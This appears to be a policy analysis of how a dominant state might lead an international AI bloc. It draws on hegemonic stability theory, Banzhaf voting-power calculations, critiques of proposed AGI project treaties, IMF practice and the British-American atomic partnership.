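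Eichengreen gives a reason why a leader might prefer paying allies to punishing them. Suppose two countries share a system of fixed exchange rates. A country that devalues takes 20 units of output from the other, but it also does 30 units of damage to the system, which the two bear in proportion to their size. (The structure is Eichengreen's, but the numbers are invented.) If the countries are the same size, the one that devalues bears 15 units of the damage and comes out 5 ahead. The other could then gain 5 by retaliating, which would leave both 30 worse off than at the start, so neither devalues first.

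If one country is instead nine times as large as the other, the small one bears only 3 of the damage, so it gains 17 by devaluing. The large one loses 47. If it retaliates, it recovers 20 but bears another 27 of damage, so it would do better to offer the small country a little over 17 to keep to the rules. In Eichengreen's account, the leader therefore becomes more inclined to bribe as it grows. He adds that when the same countries meet repeatedly, a government may punish at a loss to build a reputation, and he cites work suggesting that large countries can do this most efficiently.

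This reassuring result depends on retaliation damaging the whole system. Eichengreen's logic applies if A responds to a dispute by withdrawing from the bloc's shared accident reporting, because A then harms itself along with everyone else. But if A suspends B's accounts, it loses only B's business. We should therefore expect an AI leader to be more generous over shared safety work than over access to models.

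### Why a leader might tie its own hands

John Ikenberry argues, in Lanoszka's summary, that a dominant state can do well by restraining itself. After the Second World War, the United States passed up chances to exploit weaker states for short-term gain. It built an order based on rules, gave those states a voice in it and made commitments that limited its own freedom. This won their consent and made its preferred arrangements the status quo, so they might last after its advantage had gone. In an AI bloc, A might give B, C and D a real say in export control rules now because it expects to have less influence in ten years.

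Randall Schweller objected that all great powers, including liberal democracies, use their strength to pursue their interests. The United States did not always restrain itself during the Cold War, particularly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. His objection also makes consent hard to interpret, since a weak state may agree to an order because it likes the terms or because it has no other choice.

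Lanoszka doubts that we can sort leaders by how much coercion they use, since nobody can say how much would make a benevolent leader a coercive one. He proposes asking instead whether a leader dominates other states, meaning that it supervises their policy choices and has prerogatives over their standing. A leader could treat its allies kindly for years and still dominate them. If A can end B's access to frontier models at its own discretion, B depends on A's goodwill even while A is generous. The distinction helps us assess the risk of drift, because we can infer the leader's present wishes from a record of good treatment, but rather little about what it could do if those wishes changed.

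### How the theory fared against the record

The simplest test is whether the world economy became less open as American dominance declined. Krasner predicted in 1976 that it would, but when he revisited the question with Webb in 1989, the figures did not support his prediction.

| | Mid-1950s | 1970 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output as a share of OECD output | 57.7% | 40.4% | 39.8% |
| US share of world trade | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
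| US share of world monetary reserves | 42.4% | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| Growth of trade for each 1% growth of world output | 1.26% | 1.40% (1970s) | 1.38% (1980–87) |

Trade kept growing faster than output, and international bank lending grew from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. Governments agreed on another round of tariff cuts in the late 1970s, after American power had peaked. The evidence on non-tariff barriers is less clear. Between 1980 and 1983, the share of manufactured imports they affected rose from 6 to 13 percent in the United States and from 11 to 15 percent in the European Community, but no comparable figures exist for earlier decades.

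Oil is the best evidence for the theory. Arab exporters tried an embargo after the 1967 Middle East war, but it failed because the United States had enough spare capacity to replace the lost oil. By 1973 it no longer did, and the embargo worked. Dominance over this one input mattered a great deal, even though the wider economy stayed open.

Webb and Krasner consider several defences of the theory. The United States may still have been a hegemon, since its economy remained by far the largest. The effects of its decline may have been delayed. Kindleberger was mostly concerned with crises, and in the early 1980s the United States still provided emergency loans to indebted countries and kept its market open. These defences are reasonable, but together they leave very little evidence that could count against the theory.

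Webb and Krasner prefer an explanation based on security. A state normally has to worry that a trading partner will gain more than it does and become a threat. Members of the same alliance can worry less, so the United States traded freely with Western Europe and Japan even while they were catching up. It restricted trade with the Soviet bloc even though this hurt American exporters. An AI leader may be generous to its allies for the same reason, but we would expect it to become less generous if it came to see them mainly as commercial or military competitors.

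Eichengreen tested the theory on money, where Kindleberger's lender of last resort should matter most.

| Period | Dominant economy | What Eichengreen found |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, to 1914 | Britain | Smooth adjustment in Europe, partly at the expense of poorer countries; in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England was a likelier borrower than lender |
| Between the wars | None | Central banks competed for gold; France and the United States held nearly 63% of it by the end of 1932 |
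| Bretton Woods, early years | United States | The clearest case of a dominant lender, including $11.6bn in Marshall Plan grants |
| Bretton Woods, 1960s | United States, less securely | The ten leading financial powers organised rescues together |

Bretton Woods was the postwar system of exchange rates fixed to the dollar. The theory fits the interwar years and the late 1940s fairly well, but it fits the other two periods less well because even the leading economy needed other countries' help.

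The Bretton Woods negotiations of 1944 are especially useful for judging whether a leader dictates, because Britain was exhausted by war and dependent on American goods and loans. The United States wanted the new International Monetary Fund to be able to veto changes in exchange rates, and then proposed that 80 percent of members approve them. Britain won the right to devalue without the Fund's objection when its economy was fundamentally out of balance, and to control movements of capital. The United States conceded on these rules but held firm on its own costs. Keynes's plan could have exposed it to $23 billion of obligations, and the final agreement limited them to $2.75 billion.

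Eichengreen attributes Britain's success partly to able negotiators and partly to timing. The United States wanted an agreement during the war, when most of its other allies could take little part in the talks, so it had few chances to play one country off against another. Junior members of an AI bloc would probably also do best by negotiating early and together, while the leader still wants their signatures.

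Stone and colleagues conclude that hegemonic stability theory has been thoroughly discredited, though they still think the distribution of power matters. Their conclusion seems fair for the claim that order requires a hegemon. But the evidence for and against the theory is thin, because it grew out of only two cases, nineteenth-century Britain and postwar America, and neither could cut off another country's access to its main product within a day.

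### Four questions to ask about an AI bloc's leader

The disputes above suggest four things to find out about a leader. The table gives the prediction that follows from each answer alone.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the leader exclude members? | It bargains or coerces | It provides, and others ride free |
| Can it tax them? | It makes them pay for shared goods | It pays itself or asks for volunteers |
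| Does it expect to need them later? | It restrains itself and may accept binding rules | It takes what it can now |
| Is its lead growing? | It forms a small group and demands a lot | It accepts more members and asks less of each |

Whether the leader can exclude its allies will differ by product, so the same government might coerce them over hosted models and subsidise them over published safety research. Classifying the whole bloc by its most prominent product would be a mistake.

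The leader could tax members without taking money, for example by requiring them to buy its companies' services, host its data centres or enforce its export rules. It must be able to tell who has complied and penalise those who refuse. A tax can also leave members better off. In the earlier example, B would pay up to 7.8 units for access to A's 12, so it would still gain from a compulsory charge of 4. Lanoszka, discussing Gilpin, similarly argues that weaker states have little reason to object to a charge if they gain on balance. We should therefore compare the charge with the member's outside option before calling the leader exploitative, and then ask whether the leader could raise the charge at will.

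The third question, about future need, probably matters most. Being able to exclude and tax allies gives the leader the means to coerce them, but whether it wants to depends on how much it expects to need them later. Gowa's reply to Conybeare depends on the leader caring about later dealings, and so does Ikenberry's case for self-restraint. Both arguments would be much weaker if American officials came to believe that superintelligence would soon make allies unnecessary. Public statements of friendship are poor evidence of what the leader expects. Investments that are worthwhile only if the alliance lasts, such as building factories on allied territory or training allied staff on sensitive systems, are better evidence.

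Stone and colleagues find that a large leader forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute intensively, while a smaller leader settles for a broader coalition with shallower commitments. They also find that the larger leader builds institutions. In their model, these institutions serve to detect and punish defectors faster, so the finding need not contradict the idea that a leader creates binding rules because it fears decline. Such an institution could help the leader police other members without restraining the leader itself. One test of whether an AI bloc's institutions restrain its leader is whether inspectors can examine the leader's laboratories as well as everyone else's.

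A leader's generosity may also reduce its lead. Eichengreen describes this happening under Bretton Woods, when other countries needed dollars as reserves but every dollar they held was a claim on America's gold. From 1965, foreign governments' claims exceeded the gold stock. Van Ham reports the broader argument that smaller states gain relatively more from a hegemon's order and so catch up with it. If sharing models helped allies build rival models, an AI leader would face the same problem and might start to ration access. If the leader's computing advantage kept growing anyway, it could share more without losing its lead, but it would also have less reason to accept limits on itself.

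### Whether the allies should accept leadership

One reason to accept a leader is speed. Kindleberger doubted that the International Monetary Fund could manage a crisis, because its decisions take time and a last-resort lender may have to act within hours. If thieves copied a dangerous model or an AI system began attacking infrastructure, a council of ministers might not meet in time to order the servers shut down. A leader can also give everyone a single standard to follow. Eichengreen found that Britain and the United States stabilised the monetary system largely by setting a policy that other central banks could coordinate around, and that the choice of policy mattered less than having a common one. A shared safety standard would likewise stop companies from moving risky work to the most permissive member. Without a leader, governments may also block or undercut one another. Around 1930,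 central banks raised interest rates in turn to attract gold, but the increases offset one another and made the slump worse.

One argument against depending on a dominant country is that it may not act. The United States had the resources to help in 1931 but mostly looked after itself. A leader's choices also follow its domestic politics. President Hoover signed the 1930 tariff despite the protests of 1,028 economists, and other countries suffered for it. A single standard spreads the leader's mistakes to every member, and leaves no member doing anything different that might reveal them. The weakest members may also bear the burden of stability that others enjoy, as poorer countries did under the gold standard. Allies that can refuse the leader's terms sometimes get better rules, such as the room to devalue that Britain secured in 1944. Finally, dominance does not last. A bloc that depends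 on one country's strength may have to rebuild its institutions when that strength declines, or may find that the leader has used its years of dominance to make itself impossible to challenge.

Speed is the strongest argument for leadership, but it applies to only a few decisions. An emergency shutdown may have to happen within hours, and the leader can reverse a mistaken one the next day. Export rules, safety standards and terms of access take months to write anyway, and errors in them last longer. Acting quickly also doesn't always require a single leader. In 1931 Britain borrowed $650 million from a group of creditors in New York and Paris with minimal delay, although the money failed to save the pound.

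## Testing whether votes and vetoes would bind the leader

A bloc's members have time to vote on export rules, safety standards and terms of access. A vote restrains A only if the rules let the other members win it and A then obeys. We can check the rules by counting coalitions. Whether A would obey depends on what it would lose by ignoring the result.

### Counting the votes that decide

The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, which takes its name from John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting. To calculate it, we list every coalition, meaning every group of members that might vote yes together. A coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Then

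voting power of a member = number of coalitions to which it is critical ÷ the sum of those numbers for all members

The table applies this to the example bloc. Members first hold votes in proportion to their resources (60, 20, 12 and 8). The bloc then caps A at 40 votes and divides the other 60 among B, C and D, again in proportion to resources (30, 18 and 12). A simple majority is more than 50 votes. Each cell under a voting rule names the critical members, and a dash marks a losing coalition.

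| Coalition | Votes | Simple majority | 67 needed | Votes with cap | Simple majority with cap | 67 needed with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | A | — | 40 | — | — |
| A, B | 80 | A | A, B | 70 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 72 | A | A, C | 58 | A, C | — |
| A, D | 68 | A | A, D | 52 | A, D | — |
| B, C, D | 40 | — | — | 60 | B, C, D | — |
| A, B, C | 92 | A | A | 88 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 88 | A | A | 82 | A | A, B |
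| A, C, D | 80 | A | A | 70 | A | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A | A | 100 | Nobody | A |

B, C and D lose under every rule if they vote alone or in pairs, so those coalitions are not in the table. A member's index is its share of all the letters in a column. With 67 votes needed and no cap, for example, A appears seven times and the others once each, so A has seven-tenths of the voting power.

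| Rule | A | B | C | D | Can A pass a proposal alone? | Can A block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| 67 needed | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | No | Yes |
| Simple majority with cap | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | No | No |
| 67 needed with cap | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | No | Yes |

### What caps and thresholds do

A drafter who combines a cap with a high threshold to protect the junior members can undo the cap's effect. In the example, the cap lets B, C and D outvote A with their 60 votes, but raising the threshold to 67 gives A its veto back. A has a veto whenever the other members together have too few votes to pass a proposal. With a threshold of 67, the cap would have to be 33 or lower to remove the veto.

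The exact level of a cap often matters less than the negotiators may think. Under a simple majority, caps of 40 and 49 give every member the same voting power because the same coalitions win. The junior members could therefore let A keep nine more votes without losing any voting power. Small changes to a threshold, however, can matter a great deal. If the uncapped bloc raises its threshold from 67 to 70, A and D can no longer pass a proposal with their combined 68 votes. D is then never critical, and its voting power falls from 10 percent to zero.

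The index also does not measure how often a bloc can act. A has 50 percent of the voting power under both capped rules, but half of the 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes pass a proposal under a simple majority, while only five do under a threshold of 67. If A is content with existing policy, it will prefer the higher threshold.

### Why voting power is not the same as getting one's way

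The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely and ignores what the members want. In the earlier example of a common level of chip export controls, A wants 80, B wants 50, C wants 40 and D wants 30. If each member votes for whichever level is closer to its own, 50 beats every alternative under the cap and a simple majority, because B, C and D would vote against anything higher, and A and B would vote against anything lower. So B gets exactly the level it wants, even though the index gives it 17 percent of the voting power and A 50 percent.

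With a threshold of 67 and no cap, the result depends on where the bloc starts. If controls are already at 50, they stay there, because none of the others wants to raise them and A will veto any cut. If the bloc is new and has no common controls, A can propose a level of 80 that the members must take or leave. B will vote yes, since 80 is closer to what it wants than 0 is, and the proposal passes with 80 votes. A can then veto every later attempt to lower the level, although three of the four members want it lower. If B had made the proposal instead, it could have got a level of 50. A junior member should therefore check who writes the proposals and what happens if a vote fails, as well as the threshold.

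A may also be able to get the vote it needs by offering something in return. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models bargaining in a committee where some members have a veto and others do not. In every equilibrium, the members without a veto get none of the benefit. Suppose the example bloc is dividing 100 units of computing time. With a threshold of 67, A needs just one partner. If C asks for ten units in return for its vote, D can ask for five, and B can then ask for even less. The index gives B, C and D 10 percent of the voting power each, but competition could leave them with almost nothing in return for their votes.

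B, C and D can avoid this by agreeing always to vote together. A and the group would then each have a veto and 50 percent of the voting power, whereas B, C and D had 30 percent between them when they voted separately. With the cap and a simple majority, the group would win every vote. But A can still offer one of them a good private deal to break ranks.

### The rules in two proposed AI projects

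Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains the more detailed voting rules. MacAskill wants a coalition of mostly democratic countries to build artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He models the project on the satellite organisation Intelsat, which also gave votes in proportion to investment. He says many of his specifics are probably wrong and offers them for others to criticise.

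The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, which MacAskill divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing (those that follow the project's limits on training) | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
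| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries yes, companies no |

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States can decide them alone. MacAskill acknowledges this and thinks the project would otherwise be neither feasible nor quick enough. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which laboratory gets the work, limits on the values that developers give the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and changes to the treaty, but not hiring, budgets or the timing of training runs.

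Enforcement of the project's agreements is on the list, but this helps the junior members less than it seems to. Together they can never hold more than 48 percent of the equity, so the United States could veto any action against itself.

MacAskill's summary of the rules also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, but his draft treaty omits this condition. The omission could matter a great deal, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of those votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 percent. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone, including changing the treaty. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought the 23 percent, if unsold shares carry no votes.

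The founders' condition would require six of the nine founders to agree, so the United States would need five partners. If only founders vote, the United States has 78 percent of the votes and meets the two-thirds requirement by itself, so the outcome depends on the founders' condition. There are 93 winning coalitions. All of them would fail without the United States, and 35 would fail without any given one of the other founders, which gives the United States 25 percent of the voting power and the others about 9 percent each. Without the condition, the United States would have 100 percent. Such a treaty should therefore restore the condition and specify whether "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all equity or only of the equity that carries votes.

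MacAskill also suggests that a small group of other democracies should form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to have more bargaining power and to check it more effectively afterwards. In the example bloc, a coalition of four founders that always voted together could block any major decision under the founders' condition, since only five founders would be left.

Belfield is less specific, but he names a model for each of the three voting methods he considers for his joint project. His model for consensus is the UN Security Council, although only its five permanent members have a veto. His model for majority voting is the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, where each state has one vote. For weighted voting, he cites the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where each state gets the same number of basic votes, plus more for its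 contributions.

In the example bloc, every member has 25 percent of the voting power under either unanimity or one member, one vote, but only unanimity lets A block a proposal by itself. The effect of the IMF's method depends on what share of the votes the bloc divides equally. If it divides 20 percent equally and the rest by contribution, A still has 53 percent of the votes and can win every simple-majority vote alone. The bloc would have to divide about 29 percent equally for A to lose its majority.

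Belfield expects the American government to keep the decisions for itself because all three methods could lead to gridlock or leave it outvoted. The allies could still negotiate terms before joining and raise concerns later. MacAskill's design gives the allies votes, but those votes would never change the result of most decisions, so the two projects may differ less in practice than in their formal rules.

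### When the leader can act alone

So far we have assumed that A obeys every vote. In the earlier calculation with one issue, A wants the policy p to be 0, B wants it to be 1, and V is what A would lose without the others' contributions. A's loss from a policy is p², so if the members vote for p = 0.5, A loses 0.25 by obeying.

| What the others' contributions are worth to A (V) | Highest p that A will obey | Result of a vote for p = 0.5 |
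|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.6 | A obeys |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | A is indifferent |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | A ignores the vote or leaves |

The voting rules are the same in every row. If V falls from 0.36 to 0.09, perhaps because A has built its own chip factories, the vote no longer restrains A, even though the treaty hasn't changed. A member that wants to know whether its vote can restrain A should therefore watch V as closely as the voting rules.

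The table also assumes that all the junior members would withdraw their help if A ignored the vote. Suppose that B's contribution is worth 0.16 to A, C's 0.12 and D's 0.08, for a total of 0.36. If only B would withdraw, A risks losing just 0.16, so it would accept nothing above p = 0.4 and would ignore a vote for 0.5. A might therefore ignore even a vote that the junior members won easily, if it expects two of them to keep cooperating.

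Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, studies a similar problem, in which a superpower bargains with states that have conflicting interests and a veto. He shows that if the superpower can act outside the institution, alone or with an ally, it can get agreements that the others would otherwise have vetoed. But these agreements are usually not what the superpower would most prefer.

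The formula reproduces both results. Suppose the policy is at 0.8 and B can veto any change. If A had no choice but to stay, B would veto any reduction. But A loses 0.64 at 0.8 and would lose only 0.36 by acting alone, so its threat to leave is credible. If B's gain from the bloc, S, is 0.64 as before, the two will settle somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. B's veto doesn't keep the policy at 0.8, but A still has to concede something to get B's help.

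Voeten adds that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act alone can, under some conditions, lead it to act alone. If B wrongly believes that A values B's help at 0.81, B will expect A to accept a policy of 0.8 and will veto the compromise. A then leaves, although both would have preferred a policy of 0.5. Vague threats are therefore dangerous for both sides, and a leader that never intends to leave may do better to say so.

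In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber asks why states stay in arrangements that make them worse off. He argues that the states that benefit have "go-it-alone power", because many of them would still benefit if the losers left. The losers cannot restore the earlier situation, so they must choose between a bad position inside and a worse one outside. Gruber applies this to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. When Mexico sought free trade with the United States, for example, the United States and Canada already had an agreement, and Mexico could not undo it.

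A bloc can change S in the same way. Suppose B would at first gain 0.34 from joining, so it would accept any policy of about 0.42 or above. A then forms the bloc with C and D and reserves scarce chips for members. This makes B's position outside worse by 0.30, which raises S to 0.64, and B will now accept a policy of 0.2. B joins voluntarily and might vote for the policy, but it could still be worse off than before the bloc existed. A signature or a yes vote is therefore weak evidence that a junior member is content with the terms. We should compare its position with both what it had before the bloc and what it would have if it left.

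Gruber and Voeten make different assumptions about how much the stronger states need the others. In Gruber's cases, the stronger states could carry on profitably without the others, so they have little reason to compromise. Voeten's superpower can act alone but would often prefer an agreement. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions but disputes his explanation of why they have grown in number and strength. That criticism matters less here, because whether a junior member could be trapped in an AI bloc does not depend on why such blocs have become common.

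For now, the United States seems closer to Voeten's case, because it needs Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines. If it could replace them, or if its leaders thought they no longer mattered, Gruber's account would fit better.

### How the United States steers the IMF

A leader that can control what members vote on may not have to threaten to leave. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, asks how the United States could control the IMF's activities with only 17 percent of the votes. That share is enough to veto constitutional changes that need 85 percent, such as amendments to the Fund's charter, but not to win a vote on a loan. Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder that controls a company because the other shareholders leave the work to it.

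According to Stone, the IMF has two sets of rules. The formal rules apply in ordinary times, when the staff have a good deal of freedom to make policy. The informal rules let the United States take temporary control when it has an urgent strategic interest. The other leading states tolerate this as long as it does not happen too often, because it makes the Fund more useful to the United States and makes the United States less likely to act outside it. If Stone is right, these states have accepted weaker votes to keep the strongest member inside the Fund.

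Two practices that look like protection for the other members help the United States exercise this control. One is unanimity. The managing director brings a finished loan agreement to the Executive Board, which cannot amend it and almost always approves it unanimously. Countries therefore have to shape the proposal beforehand to have influence, and the United States is usually the only one that tries, although France and Britain do so for some of their former colonies in Africa. The other is secrecy. Board members do not see the documents that set the limits of a negotiation or join the missions that conduct it, unless they represent the borrower. But the American director routinely interviewed mission chiefs before and after their trips to Latin America, and senior Treasury officials followed the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea in detail. The IMF's location in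 Washington also helps the United States.

Stone tested his account on the conditions the IMF attached to loans to 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on public debt, and counted how many the Fund tested at each review. He expected American intervention to reduce the number, since the United States would be doing a favour for a friendly government. He also expected it to help only countries that were important to the United States and in enough trouble to ask for it.

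The records show when a loan programme began but not which requests the Fund turned down, so Stone estimated separately how likely each country was to apply and how likely the Fund was to agree. Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to get approval. Aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference.

Borrowers that received more American aid also faced fewer conditions, but only if they were at least as financially vulnerable as average. In highly vulnerable countries with capable governments, an increase of one standard deviation in American aid (a typical difference between borrowers) reduced the number of categories of conditions by a third. In countries that received no American aid, vulnerability had no effect on the conditions. A borrower's quota, which largely determines its votes in the Fund, had no detectable effect either. Having an influential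 ally in the Fund seems to have helped these governments more than their own votes did.

Foreign aid is an indirect measure of American interest, and countries that receive a lot of it differ from others in many ways. Stone replies that some unmeasured difference might explain why aid recipients face fewer conditions, but would hardly explain why the effect appears only when they are vulnerable. This is a fairly strong argument, though the results show a pattern in the Fund's decisions, not what happened in any particular negotiation. They also concern exceptions for friendly borrowers, so they don't show that the United States wrote the Fund's ordinary policy.

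Later work suggests that the ordinary policy may favour the leader too. In *Multinational Banks and IMF Conditionality*, Dang and Stone find that American firms make about 29 percent more financial mergers and acquisitions in countries whose IMF programmes include conditions on the financial sector. The effect on firms from other countries is much weaker. This does not prove that the United States asked for the conditions to help its banks. But a leader whose companies do best under the standard rules can benefit while rarely intervening, so an observer who looks only for interventions will miss part of its advantage.

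PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, reports that Stone's 2011 book, *Controlling Institutions*, still concludes that the United States "runs the show" at the IMF. Stone also stresses that informal procedures change as states change their strategies and as power shifts between them. An assessment of an AI bloc's informal practices will therefore go out of date, and a leader could give up formal votes without giving up much control.

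If an AI bloc worked like the IMF, a secretary-general would propose which members got access to a new model, and a council would approve the proposal unanimously. To find out who had influence, an observer would need the earlier drafts, the dates on which each government saw them, and a record of who met the technical staff. It would also help to find decisions on which A and the majority had wanted different outcomes. If there are none, we can't judge from the voting record whether A would obey the majority.

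Stone thinks the main danger in delegating authority to an international organisation is that its strongest member will capture it. States therefore delegate more where their long-term interests agree, as they largely did over financial stability, and less where they expect lasting conflict, as over trade. For an AI bloc, this suggests that B, C and D could safely give a central office a good deal of freedom over accident reports and safety tests. They should be more careful about letting it decide who gets chips or which exports to stop, because A's companies compete with theirs.

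### Five channels to inspect

Host-country law can override a vote if the bloc's equipment or contractors are in A. Belfield expects his partnership's computing clusters to be in the United States. MacAskill would put half of his project's clusters there and contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An international organisation can negotiate legal immunity for its own premises, but an American contractor would probably still have to obey American orders. No ally had a vote when the American government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Junior members should ask which country's courts can give orders to the companies that run the models, and whether the founding treaty specifies what happens when such an order conflicts with a vote.

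Staffing affects what reaches a vote, because the people who write the proposals, run the safety tests and estimate how much computing is available decide which choices the council sees. Counting staff by nationality is a start, but what matters most is who holds the senior technical posts and who can dismiss them. If A lends most of the engineers and they return to its agencies afterwards, they have a reason to favor A. B can depend on them less by having a few experts of its own who can check their figures.

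Security clearances can turn equal votes into unequal ones. Belfield would let the American national security community run the physical, cyber and personnel security of the clusters. He notes that many government facilities require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and that clearance can involve intrusive vetting and limits on foreign travel. Companies in the United States may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. Some of these rules would be necessary, because a stolen model could be very dangerous, but they would also let A decide which of B's officials could read the evidence before a vote. One way to check for this is to compare how many people from each member applied for clearance, how many received it and how long they waited.

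Custody of model weights determines who can carry on after a dispute. Belfield describes two ways to give members access: through a central service, or through copies held by licensed organisations in each country. A can cut B off from a central service whatever the council has decided, while a copy would let B keep the current model, though it may not get the next one. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the model. Each founder would have the same power, and six of the other eight could in principle unlock a model without the United States. This would constrain the United States much more than its 52 percent of the votes suggests. MacAskill proposes the arrangement, along with kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tries to take full control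 after the project succeeds. He would use encryption only if it is technically feasible, and it may not be enough by itself, because operators have to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building then has the best opportunity to copy it.

Emergency powers can suspend an agreement just when the other members most need it. Belfield expects the American government to rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, which requires companies to complete government orders before any others. Suppose the bloc votes to give B, C and D 40 of a data centre's 100 units of computing. If A's government then places an emergency order for 70 units, the company must supply those first, leaving only 30 for the others. The vote still stands, and the company has broken no law. The junior members need to know who can declare such an emergency, how long it can last without their consent, and whether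 A must replace the computing afterwards.

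## Comparing the bloc with the wartime atomic partnership and Intelsat

Most rules for an AI bloc are still only proposals, so we can't yet see whether a leader will obey or evade them. Older partnerships over new technologies show what can happen to such rules after ten or twenty years in use.

### Choosing precedents

A precedent is useful here if the technology affected the balance of power, one member contributed most of the resources, and the partnership lasted long enough for its terms to change. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often suggest as a model for AI, does not meet the second condition because no member dominates it.

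Comparing cases with different outcomes also helps. Someone who studied only partnerships in which the leader took over would find many reasons for the takeovers, but couldn't tell which of those reasons were also present where the leader made concessions.

The British-American partnership on the atomic bomb and Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, both pass these tests. The United States led both, and both had the Soviet Union as a rival for most of the time. Yet American control tightened in the atomic partnership until 1958, while it loosened in Intelsat.

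### How Britain lost its early lead

In 1941 Britain's Maud Committee reported that scientists could build a uranium bomb. According to Brown's history of British-American nuclear cooperation, the committee thought one might be ready by the end of 1943. The physicist Mark Oliphant toured the United States to draw attention to the report. But a year later the British project, Tube Alloys, had made little progress, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the plants it needed. The United States could build them, and it had started the Manhattan Project.

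Britain's main contribution had been its ideas, which lost their bargaining value once the Americans learned them. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in June 1942 to share everything, but did not put the agreement in writing. The International Churchill Society (2013) remarks that the Americans in charge of the project could therefore be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be. On 2 December scientists in Chicago produced the first chain reaction. Thirteen days later Bush, who chaired the American committee overseeing the work, asked for at least $315 million and for clear instructions about what to exchange with the British (Bush, 1942, *Present Status and Future Program*). By February Churchill was complaining that the War Department wanted to hear about British experiments but would not share any information about its own (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special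 Assistant (Hopkins)*).

Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the partnership at Quebec in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other, and required each to get the other's consent before using it against a third party or passing information to one. On paper Britain had a veto over the use of the bomb, although the United States was paying far more of the cost. Britain consented in July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan, so the United States never had to decide whether to obey a refusal.

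In return, Britain let the American President decide what commercial benefits it could get from atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the work, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, so the Americans had no majority. The limits on information were probably more important. Committee members and their close advisers could share everything, and researchers working on the same problem could share their results. Britain would need large plants if it wanted its own bomb, but information about designing, building and running them could be exchanged only under separate arrangements that the committee had to approve.

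General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, limited British participation from the start, according to a comment by his biographer Robert Norris on Restricted Data's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). Even when the Quebec Agreement forced Groves to allow some exchange, he controlled the process. Equal numbers on a committee gave Britain little influence over what American engineers told their British colleagues from day to day.

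### From the McMahon Act to the 1958 agreement

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this promise and had to ask the British for one.

*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, describes a dispute over a statement that the American, British and Canadian leaders signed in November 1945, calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain later decided to build reactors for making plutonium and asked for help, Truman replied that the words covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him they meant plant designs. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the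 war and was entitled to the results. He also complained that the Americans cooperated over raw materials, where they gained, but much less where Britain would gain.

Attlee was in the position of a junior member that has closed its own AI laboratory and then finds that the leader reads its promises narrowly. The Quebec Agreement had called it wasteful to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic, so Britain emerged from the war without any. (Anderson's warning suggests that it couldn't have built many anyway.)

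In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The Act tightly restricted the release of information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them, and made no exception for Britain.

Britain still had uranium ore that the United States wanted. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. When the United States reopened negotiations in late 1947, four of its five objectives concerned uranium. The resulting agreement of January 1948, the Modus Vivendi, led to allocations that gave the Americans most of the ore. The two sides also agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. But the new agreement replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

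Britain's ore stocks then fell to what its own programme needed, and Arneson reports that the United States shared less than Britain would have liked. Britain had traded a stockpile, which it could hand over only once, for cooperation that the United States could narrow whenever it chose.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Britain and the United States signed an agreement to exchange such information the next day.

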